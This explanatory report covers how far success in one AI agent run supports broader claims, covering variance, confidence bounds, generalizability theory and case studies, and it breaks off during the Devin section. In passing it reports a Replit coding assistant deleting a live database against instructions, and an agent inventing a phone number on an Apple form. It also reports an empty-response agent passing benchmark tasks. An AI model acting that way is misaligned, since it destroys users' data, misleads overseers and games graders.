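# Transfer tests for AI agent workflows: from one successful run to general evidence

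## Agents, runs and the claims a run is used to support

A transfer test is an experiment that checks whether an AI agent that has succeeded at one task also succeeds at others. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes actions such as looking up records, changing them and sending messages until it finishes the job or gives up. Companies now use agents to serve customers, settle disputes and run internal systems. People often watch an agent do a job once or a few times and conclude that they can trust it to do that job. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents that looked capable in internal assessments failed in use. In one case, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

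### One refund

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle returns. A customer writes that she wants to return a steel water bottle for a refund of $54.04. The agent identifies her, finds her order, reads the shop's return rules and asks her to confirm. It then calls a function in the shop's software that registers the return and specifies the credit card to refund, and it tells her the amount. Afterwards, the order database shows the return with the correct item and card. The bottle and its price come from a test case in *$\tau$-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a collection of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer.

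In this report, an *agent* is a language model together with a *harness*. The harness is everything around the model's weights (the numbers set during training): the instructions it receives, the tools it can call, its memory, any stored skills, and the control code that passes messages back and forth. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that researchers use "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" for the same thing. Changing either the model or the harness makes a different agent.

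A *workflow* is a fixed procedure, written by a person or an AI, that an agent follows to do one kind of job. In this example, the agent identifies the customer, finds the order, checks the rules, gets her confirmation, registers the return and states the amount. The *task* is this one customer's request, together with the state of the shop's records when she makes it and a standard for success. A *run* is one attempt at the task from start to finish. The *trajectory* is the record of that run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines it as a single sequence that begins with the opening instructions and then alternates the model's outputs and tool calls with the environment's replies.

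A *grader* decides whether the run succeeded. It can be a program, another model or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trajectory from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The $\tau$-bench grader is a program that compares the final database with the only correct one and searches the agent's messages for the figures the customer needed. Anthropic sketches more checks for a refund. The agent must have verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than 100 dollars, the ticket must be marked resolved, and a language model judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with their graders, used to compare agents. $\tau$-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

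### What can differ the next time

The same customer could send the same message tomorrow and get a different run. A language model writes by drawing each token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always take the likeliest token, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause some random variation. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each, on 500 programming tasks. The gap between the highest and lowest of a configuration's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores still varied at temperature zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then reached different solutions.

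The wording of the request may also change. One customer may write "end my plan" and another "cancel my subscription", but both want the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models paraphrased instructions and found that some were much more sensitive to the rewording than others. Most of these models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, though one might expect those to cause more trouble than rewording.

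Those tools and data do change, though, sometimes in worse ways than a renamed field. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had AI systems build customer-service agents for simulated businesses and planted defects in some of the businesses' software, including a write that goes through and then times out. In the refund case, the agent would see an error although the shop had already registered the return. A workflow that simply tries again might then pay the customer twice, and a single run without the error would not reveal this.

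The task itself is harder in the full $\tau$-bench version, although the right outcome in the database is still the return of one water bottle. The customer also wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order, and the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. She will choose whichever saves her more money, but wants to hear both figures.

The shop may also switch to a newer model, or change a setting on the old one. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks from Meta's own code. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% of them at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8%, and its predecessor GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Even if the average rises, the agent may fail some tasks that the old version solved. Hardy and colleagues found that a new harness can also change which tasks a model solves without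 raising its overall score.

Finally, the grader may differ, so the same conversation can pass one time and fail the next. On two further benchmarks that Shahidi and colleagues built, up to one in six verdicts changed between identical runs. A grader from a different model family ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher, enough to move a borderline case across a fixed pass mark.

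### Six claims

Someone who has seen the bottle refund go well may use it to support any of the following claims, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. Each claim needs its own test.

1. *It happened once.* The agent handled this return correctly on this occasion. The test is to inspect the outcome and the trajectory.
2. *It will happen again on the same task.* The same request, against the same records, will usually end the same way. The test is to reset the records and repeat the run many times.
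3. *It survives harmless changes to the task.* The customer may phrase her request differently, or the database may list its fields in another order. The test is to run altered versions that have the same right answer.
4. *It holds for new tasks of the same kind.* The workflow handles other customers, products and clauses of the return rules. The test uses held-out tasks, which neither the workflow nor its builder has met before the workflow is final.
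5. *It holds for other benchmarks, domains or models.* The workflow also helps with airline refunds, say, or with another model in the harness. The test is to try it there.
6. *It holds in real use.* Real customers get the right money back, month after month, at a cost the shop accepts. The test is a record of what happened in use, including what staff had to correct.

Even the modest first claim can be false. Yao and colleagues concede that their grader would pass an agent that registered the return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the $\tau$-bench airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks involve a request that the rules forbid, such as changing a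 non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Graders can also wrongly fail an agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

The order of the list is only rough because the broader claims are about averages. A workflow could succeed on nine in ten returns but fail whenever the customer paid by gift card. The claim about new tasks would then hold, even though the claim about repeating a particular task would not. A workflow could also get excellent results with a shop's own customers but be useless to an airline.

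A run that supports one claim can be very poor evidence for the next. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from a written requirement, with two example cases to practise on. When builders finished practice with scores of 90 or more out of 100, the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on six held-out cases. Most businesses should expect a smaller drop, because the held-out cases were designed to cover parts of the requirement that the examples left out, though customers also bring cases that the examples don't cover. Tuning against visible tasks can also cause benchmark overfitting, where the score rises more than the underlying ability.

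More evidence of the same kind does not close the gap either. Hardy and colleagues analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks and computed a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete agents (model and harness together), but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models alone. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same construction would have raised the figures for models by at most about 0.10, because each model had been tested in too few harnesses.

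### Expected success, and over what

Behind all six claims lies one quantity. Draw a task at random from the population the claim is about, let the agent attempt it, and note whether it succeeds. Do this again and again. The long-run share of successes is the expected success:

$$S(w, D) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{r \sim w(t)}\,[\,g(t, r)\,] = \sum_t D(t)\, p_w(t)$$

Here $w$ is the workflow with the agent that carries it out, and $D$ is the *task distribution*, the population of tasks and the probability $D(t)$ that each task $t$ comes up. A single run of $t$ is $r$, and the grader $g$ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inner average is over repeated runs of one task and gives that task's success rate $p_w(t)$, and the outer average is over tasks. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a delivered agent by the same double average, but they allow partial credit and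 set the result to zero if the agent fails to meet a basic condition, such as starting up.

The claims concern different parts of the formula. The observed refund is a single value of $g$. Success when the bottle task is repeated is $p_w(t)$ for that task alone. For claims about harmless changes, $D$ covers rewordings of that task, and for claims about new tasks of the same kind, it covers the shop's returns generally. Transfer to airlines changes $D$, and transfer to another model changes $w$. In real use, $D$ is the actual traffic, and $g$ has to reflect what customers and the shop would accept. One success shows that $p_w(t)$ is above zero for one task, but gives only a weak lower bound on success across a wider set of tasks.

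Researchers usually estimate $S$ by pass@1, the average success rate when each task gets one attempt. Two related measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ do. Unlike $S$, both depend on how successes are spread across tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task has a pass^3 of about 42%, while an agent that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and never on the rest has the same $S$ but a pass^3 of 75%.

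The distribution matters as much as the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop receives three kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Success rate | Share in an ordinary month | Share in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain return | 95% | 70% | 40% |
| Return after the deadline | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Return combined with an exchange | 30% | 10% | 30% |

Expected success is 81.5% in the ordinary month and 65% in January, with the same model, harness and workflow throughout.

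A claim of generality can't be tested until someone specifies the distribution $D$. "It can handle refunds" doesn't specify whether refunds include requests the agent should refuse, attempted fraud or messages in Spanish, or in what proportions. Two people can disagree about whether the agent handles refunds and both be right, because each has a different $D$ in mind. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on a benchmark's fixed questions, and generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The two require different calculations of uncertainty, and NIST wants evaluators to state which one they mean.

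The choice can change a conclusion. In one of the benchmarks that Shahidi and colleagues built, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the coding tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, practically a tie. The system that builds the benchmarks then shifted the selection towards larger code changes because this gap was too small for its purposes, and the figures became 67% and 59%. The second gap is therefore not a neutral measurement of the two models. A reader who saw only the final benchmark would conclude that Opus was clearly better at Meta's coding work, but the result applies only to code changes above a certain size.

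Convenient samples cause the same problem. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. This is sensible for finding faults, but it would give a misleading estimate of $S$ for a shop's ordinary traffic, since the set contains only requests that have already gone wrong. To estimate $S$, the shop would have to sample last month's requests in the proportions in which they arrived, including the easy ones.

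## What one success proves: the statistics

The shop has one successful refund and wants to know how often the workflow succeeds. One success supports a much weaker conclusion than most people would draw from watching the run.

### One success, then several in a row

Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate on the bottle refund. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. The exact two-sided method excludes a low rate if a result this good would have less than a 2.5% chance at that rate. The chance of success in a single attempt is $p$, so the method excludes only rates below 2.5%. It can't exclude 100%, because an agent that never fails would also have succeeded. The interval therefore runs from 2.5% to 100%.

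The exact method is conservative with so little data. Another standard method, the Wilson interval, has a lower bound of about 21%. The usual textbook formula fails here because it computes the margin of error from $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of tries, so after one success it gives a margin of zero around 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods on simulated test sets of 3 to 100 questions. Only the Wilson and Bayesian intervals matched their stated accuracy on the small sets.

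A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a distribution describing beliefs about $p$ before the run. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A success multiplies the weight of each rate by $p$, which gives a posterior density of $2p$, so the probability that the rate is below $c$ is $c^2$. After one success, there is still a 25% chance that the rate is below 50%, and only about a 10% chance that it is above 95%.

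Further successes help quickly at first. If runs are independent, an agent succeeds $n$ times in a row with probability $p^n$. A shop that only worries about a rate that is too low can put the whole 5% allowance for error at the lower end (a one-sided bound). The lowest rate that $n$ straight successes leave standing then solves

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Straight successes | Lower bound on the success rate |
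|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

After 58 successes the bound is 94.97%, so the shop needs 59 to rule out a rate below 95%. Even an agent that succeeds 99% of the time gets through 59 runs without a failure only 55% of the time. If the shop allows one failure, it needs 93 runs.

Medical researchers use the same arithmetic for side effects. They call it the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If none of $n$ patients suffers a side effect, its rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For agents, the equivalent question is how thoroughly the grader checks each run. If it doesn't check whether the customer confirmed the return, 59 passes bound only the pass rate, and the rate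 of correct refunds may be lower.

How the shop chose the runs determines what the bound applies to. If it resets the records and repeats the bottle refund 59 times, the bound applies only to that refund. If it instead draws 59 requests at random from its traffic and runs each once, the same calculation bounds the expected success rate across that traffic.

### Selection among attempts

These calculations assume that the shop counts every run. Suppose instead that a vendor runs an agent 20 times and shows the shop one recording of a success. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 20 runs is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If it succeeds 15% of the time, the probability is 96%. The recording therefore hardly distinguishes a poor agent from an excellent one. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the agent succeeds less than half the time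 is 47.5%, compared with 25% if the agent had been run only once and succeeded, and 50% before any evidence. If the vendor admits that the other 19 runs failed, the exact interval for the success rate is 0.1% to 25%.

Selective reporting can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Twenty people may each try an agent once, and only the one who got a good result writes about it. Streaks have the same problem if the tester picks them out of a longer record. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 115 runs on average to produce ten successes in a row, yet ten in a row would seem to rule out a success rate below 74%.

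The effect is large in real data. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early harness for programming tasks, solved 17.94% of a benchmark's tasks in an average run. Over six runs it solved 32.67% of them at least once, so keeping the best of six attempts at each task would almost double the number of successes. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on ordinary business software. On its expense reimbursement task, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A presenter could make either model look better by choosing which run to show. Repeated tuning against one test set is also a form of selection, with the added difficulty that the workflow changes between attempts.

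### More runs or more tasks

Suppose the shop counts everything and can do 100 runs. It could repeat the bottle refund 100 times, or run 100 different requests once each. To compare these plans, it has to separate the variation between runs of the same task from the variation between tasks.

The between-task variance is the variance of the tasks' success rates $p_w(t)$ across the task distribution, and it is large when the agent finds some requests easy and others nearly impossible. The within-task variance is the average of $p_w(t)(1 - p_w(t))$, the noise that remains when the same task runs again. If the shop draws $T$ tasks at random and runs each one $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

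$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat S) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{TK}.$$

The number of runs per task appears only in the second term. Take a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10, invented figures that would fit an agent with a 50% success rate overall. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance and measures the typical size of the error in the estimate, depends heavily on how the shop spends its 100 runs:

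| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

A hundred runs of one task provide about as much evidence about performance across tasks as 1.7 runs on separately drawn tasks. The shop could not learn this from its data, because results from a single task contain no information about how much tasks differ. But 100 repeats are the right evidence for the narrower claim that the bottle refund will work again, for which runs on 100 other requests would be nearly useless.

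Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive this formula and simulate the effect of ignoring it. They gave 20 tasks success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and ran each task 20 times. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct 0.073. With more runs of the same 20 tasks, the incorrect standard error kept shrinking towards zero, while the correct one levelled off.

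How much repetition helps depends on the ratio of the two variances. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting it as an intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. In the invented example, this is 0.6. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), variation between runs of the same agent configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts, and differences between configurations accounted for the rest. That study had only four tasks, so it provides little evidence about variation between tasks.

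### Related tasks and paired comparisons

The formula also assumes that the shop draws its tasks independently. In practice, the shop might take 20 old orders and write five requests about each. If the agent misreads one order, it may fail all five requests, so the 100 tasks provide less information than 100 unrelated ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for this situation. The calculation takes each task's deviation, the amount by which its score lies above or below the overall average, and adds up the deviations within each group. It then squares the group totals and combines them:

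$$SE^2_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{D_1^2 + D_2^2 + \dots + D_G^2}{n^2}$$

Here $D_1$ to $D_G$ are the totals for the $G$ groups and $n$ is the number of tasks. If tasks in the same group tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. If the tasks in each group always succeed or fail together, every group counts as one observation. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, 1.88 times on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, and only 1.10 times on another reading test.

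Repeated runs of a task also form a cluster, because they share its goal, tools and environment. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore computes its intervals by resampling whole tasks. However, clustering needs a fair number of clusters. With only one, the deviations from the average cancel, and the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero.

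A comparison between two workflows can be more precise than either score alone if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose workflow A passes 70 of 100 requests and workflow B passes 60. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 6.7 points and could easily be due to chance. Now suppose both workflows passed the same 58 requests and failed the same 28, while only A passed 12 and only B passed 2. Pairing the results by request reduces the standard error of the difference to 3.6 points, which makes A's advantage much harder to dismiss as chance. The standard error falls because pairing removes the variation that comes from requests that are easy or hard for both workflows.

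Detecting a small improvement still takes many tasks. Miller calculates that an evaluator needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. The answer should be about 730, because Miller uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference when the example's assumptions give 1/12. But the example also assumes no run-to-run noise, which is unrealistic for agents. With the noise level from another of Miller's examples, the evaluator would need about 3,600 tasks at one run per task, or about 1,000 at ten runs per task.

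### When the task distribution changes

The statistics so far apply only to the distribution from which the shop drew its tasks. Suppose none of the sampled orders involved a gift card, and the shop now wants to use the agent for gift-card refunds. Two agents could behave identically on every other request, while one always succeeds with gift cards and the other always fails. Any sample without gift cards, even one of a million requests, would give the same results for both, so the data alone are consistent with any success rate on gift-card refunds from 0 to 100%. Milletarì and Kundu write that more attempts "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix".

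Assuming that the success rate for each kind of request stays the same can close this gap. In January, 30% of the shop's traffic moved from plain returns to late and combined ones. Under this assumption, the shift can lower the expected success rate by at most 30 points. Since the rate is 81.5% in an ordinary month, the shop can expect at least 51.5% in January, even if it doesn't know which kinds of request the agent fails at most often. If it also knows the rate for each kind, it can calculate the 65% exactly.

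Social scientists have studied this problem for decades under the name of external validity. Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) distinguishes internal validity, which is whether a treatment made a difference in the experiment itself, from external validity, which is about the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the result extends. The refund's internal validity is already in doubt, because nobody can tell whether the workflow helped without a run of the same model that lacks it. Its external validity depends on whether the result would hold for other customers and requests, other versions of the shop's software, a reworded workflow or a new model, and a different grader.

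Campbell and Stanley accept David Hume's point that logic never fully justifies a generalization. People generalize by guessing which conditions matter, and they learn from experience which guesses work. An experimenter can reasonably ignore orientation in the earth's magnetic field when testing a teaching method, but not when testing iron bars. Similarly, the shop can assume that a customer's first name is irrelevant to a refund, but the payment method is worth testing. Campbell and Stanley also assume that nature is "sticky", meaning that events closer together in time, place and measured characteristics tend to follow the same laws. On that assumption, extrapolating to next week's bottle refund is safer than extrapolating to next year's airline refund, though the assumption doesn't quantify either risk.

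Generalizability theory can quantify the effects of conditions that the shop can sample. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it for psychological and educational tests. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote their central argument that a decision maker rarely cares about the particular questions, tester and moment that produced a score, and would have accepted many others. Each set of interchangeable conditions, such as questions or testers, is a *facet*. All the acceptable conditions together form the universe, and the average over them is the *universe score*. For the refund agent, the facets might be requests, runs, simulated customers and graders. If the shop accepts any request from its ordinary traffic, the universe score is the expected success $S$. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, emphasizes that the investigator chooses the universe, and another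 investigator may reasonably want a different one.

The method first estimates how much variance each facet contributes, then uses the estimates to plan a better test. In Brennan's invented example, pupils write essays on set topics and raters mark them. Scores depend much more on the topic than on the rater. By his figures, one essay with six raters would leave an error variance of 0.24 in a pupil's average score, while six essays with one rater would leave 0.115. Both designs require six readings per pupil. A shop that has six graders examine one refund conversation is using the first design.

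A test cannot estimate the effect of a facet it holds constant. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the theory to language models that rate language learners' writing, and points out that agreement between runs of one prompt and model supports a generalization only to that prompt and model. Perfectly consistent refunds with the current model therefore provide no estimate of what will happen after an upgrade. Estimates can also be very rough when the test includes few conditions of a facet or few agents, a weakness that Shavelson and Webb call the theory's Achilles heel. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models across four harnesses and four benchmarks and obtained a generalizability coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, which is compatible with almost any conclusion about whether the models' ranking would persist elsewhere.

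Often the shop can't sample the new conditions but knows something about how they differ from the old ones. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such knowledge is enough to generalize a result. They complain that researchers readily list threats to generalization but rarely specify the assumptions that would permit it, partly because explicit assumptions invite criticism. In their method, the analyst draws a diagram of causes and effects and marks every mechanism that may differ between the old population and the new one. Leaving a mechanism unmarked commits the analyst to the assumption that it is the same in both. Rules of inference then determine whether the old result carries over and, if so, how to adjust it.

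In their simplest example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the effect in New York is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $do(x)$ means that the experimenter applied the treatment, $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is the age group and the star marks New York. For the refund agent, the treatment is giving a request to the workflow, $z$ is the kind of request and $P^*(z)$ is that kind's share of January's requests. This calculation produced the 65%.

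The right adjustment depends on why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which correlates with age but affects nothing in their example. If New Yorkers differ only in learning languages younger, the trial result needs no adjustment, and reweighting it by language skill would introduce an error. The shop would make the same mistake if it reweighted its results by message length. In ordinary months, long messages may come from customers who combine a return with an exchange, which the agent often gets wrong. In January, they may come from customers explaining that the item was a gift. The agent could handle those requests well, but the shop would wrongly predict a lower success rate.

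A change of model or a new refund function is more serious, because it may alter the success rate within every kind of request. The shop then has to mark the mechanism that produces the outcome as one that may have changed, and reweighting the old results will not help. If it has to mark every mechanism this way, the old runs provide no information about the new situation.

### What background knowledge adds

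An experienced user might object that nobody starts from a uniform prior. People know a good deal about current models, and a model that handles one refund properly probably has most of the abilities that other refunds require. One successful run should then be stronger evidence than a uniform prior implies.

One successful run is better evidence about repeats of the same task than about other tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and sometimes solved the other 35. Its average success rate was about 20%, and about a third of the total variance came from differences between runs of the same task. Given these figures, one success on a task raises the expected success rate of the next attempt at that task to about 73%. The best estimate for another task drawn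 from the same set remains about 20%.

For new tasks, the knowledge has to come mostly from evidence other than the run. Suppose the shop is as confident as if it had started with a uniform prior and then watched the agent complete eight randomly chosen refunds in a row. It would put the probability of a success rate below 50% at 0.2%, and a ninth success would lower that to 0.1%. The first eight refunds would justify the shop's confidence, and the ninth would add little. If the eight earlier successes were airline bookings, the shop would also have to assume that success with bookings carries over to refunds.

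A single run can support broader conclusions when the mechanisms behind it are known. If the shop's engineers can see in the code that every credit card passes through the same refund function, a success with one card is decent evidence about the others. An unmarked mechanism in Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams allows the same kind of inference. It is much harder to tell from the code whether the agent will correctly interpret a return rule it has not yet had to apply, so the shop would do better to test the agent on requests that involve the rule.

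## Single runs as case reports: when one is enough

Some runs are too long and expensive to repeat often. In early 2026, a researcher at Anthropic spent almost $20,000 on one attempt to have AI agents write a compiler. At that price, the 59 straight successes the shop needed to rule out a success rate below 95% would cost about $1.2 million. Evidence about work on this scale resembles a medical case report, which describes one patient in detail. A case report can establish that something happens, and sometimes how, but not how often.

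Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call such tests open-world evaluations. They use five criteria: the agent works among live users, services or platforms rather than in a sealed-off copy; the task would take a person days or weeks; there is only one task, or few enough to inspect closely; people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test; and the verdict rests mainly on a close reading of the trajectory rather than on an average score. No single criterion is decisive. The compiler agents had no internet access, but Kapoor and colleagues still count the project because it meets most of the other criteria.

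Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do. Benchmark tasks must be precise enough to grade automatically, and developers can then train models on very similar tasks, so scores may rise without much improvement on messier work. Benchmarks can understate ability because a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out) may stop an agent that could have done everything else, and because nobody can afford to spend $1,000 per attempt, with a person on call, across hundreds of tasks. An average also hides the best an agent can do with ample resources. Kapoor and colleagues care about that upper limit because abilities that appear only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread.

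They acknowledge seven limits. Other researchers can't reproduce the runs exactly. Differences between runs may exceed differences between agents, so the tests can't be used to rank models. A best-case success may be poor evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Judging the output takes experts and time, and even a careful reading of a trajectory with hundreds of millions of tokens will miss things. Human help makes it harder to tell how much credit the agent deserves. Finally, the internet keeps changing, so an agent may find a ready-made solution online, and conditions will differ if the test is repeated a year later.

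### An app for the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues founded the CRUX project to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first one, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the publishing requirements than in the code. These requirements include signing certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance questionnaires and a review by Apple. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the general-purpose harness OpenClaw, had a virtual Mac and its own Apple, GitHub and Gmail accounts. The researchers told it that this was a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help.

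Setting up took about eight hours of staff time and $50. Two dry runs, which stopped before contacting Apple, exposed faults in the setup. In the main run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People stepped in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules or the test harness. For example, Apple prevents software from approving its two-factor login dialogs, a person had to approve the release, and the harness crashed once. The agent caused the fifth by failing to find login details that the researchers had already given it. After a prompt, it found a stored key and carried on.

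The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form, from a range reserved for fiction, instead of asking for a real one. The researchers discovered this only in a later review, and Apple approved the app anyway. A grader that checked only whether the app was published would have missed the invented number. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store listing includes a screenshot with obvious formatting errors.

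The run cost about $1,000, of which development and submission took only $25. Nearly all the rest went to checking whether Apple had made a decision, because the researchers had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to subagents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The total therefore mostly reflects the checking interval and the length of Apple's queue.

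The run shows that an agent can take a simple app through the whole process with very little help. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing, since spammers could do the same. Knowing that it is possible is almost enough for a spammer, who can submit thousands of apps and tolerate many rejections. A company that needs one particular app in the store by a deadline has to know the success rate, which is still almost unknown after a single success. The run also doesn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections.

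### A browser and a compiler

In January 2026, Wilson Lin, an engineer at the coding company Cursor, had hundreds of agents based on GPT-5.2 write a web browser from scratch. They produced over a million lines of code in a week. Cursor's chief executive announced in a post that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run all week without human intervention. The post received over 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

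The browser displayed simple websites. Kapoor and colleagues describe the human role as setup only, but the setup mattered a great deal. When all the agents had equal standing, only two or three worked effectively, and the project needed a hierarchy of planners and workers.

Outsiders soon tried the browser, and one reported that the build failed with 32 errors. The software developer Simon Willison got it running. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) writes that Google's home page looked mostly correct, but with badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon floating near one of them. Eight days later, Willison (2026) wrote about a talented engineer who had used a single agent to build a solid basic renderer, the part of a browser that draws pages, in three days and 20,000 lines of code. The two products aren't equivalent, but the comparison makes it doubtful that a simple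 working browser requires hundreds of agents. Lin's run could not have settled this, because it had no comparison with a smaller team.

Even the cost is unclear. Cursor mentions trillions of tokens in describing its experiments, while Kapoor and colleagues attribute about 3 billion tokens to the browser, at a cost of $10,000 to $50,000.

The compiler is better documented. A compiler translates source code, here written in C, into instructions a computer can execute. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions. The result was 100,000 lines long and could compile a bootable version of Linux for three types of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites.

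Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and put most of his effort into their environment. He found good test suites, wrote new tests when he saw the agents making mistakes, and added automatic checks when new features kept breaking old ones. The agents got stuck compiling Linux because they all kept fixing the same bug and overwriting each other's work. Carlini then wrote a program that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files. The agents wrote the compiler without a person at the keyboard, but the run doesn't show that they could have done it without an expert.

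He also lists the compiler's faults. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, its assembler and linker (the tools that finish the translation) were still unreliable, and its output ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. The first issue users filed was that the compiler failed on "hello world", the traditional beginner's program. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes Lattner as saying that it resembles a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write.

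Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about both projects because neither had clearly specified what it was measuring. Both projects are strong evidence that agents can work productively on a well-defined task for a week or more, but much weaker evidence that agents can produce software other people would want to use.

### Devin, demonstrated and retested

People tested the coding agent Devin on a wider set of tasks after its celebrated demonstration. The startup Cognition launched Devin in March 2024 as an autonomous software engineer, with a video of it completing a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The following month, the programmer Carl Brown argued that Devin had not done the advertised job and had spent time fixing errors in its own code, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. The person who had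 posted the job then supported Brown's account.

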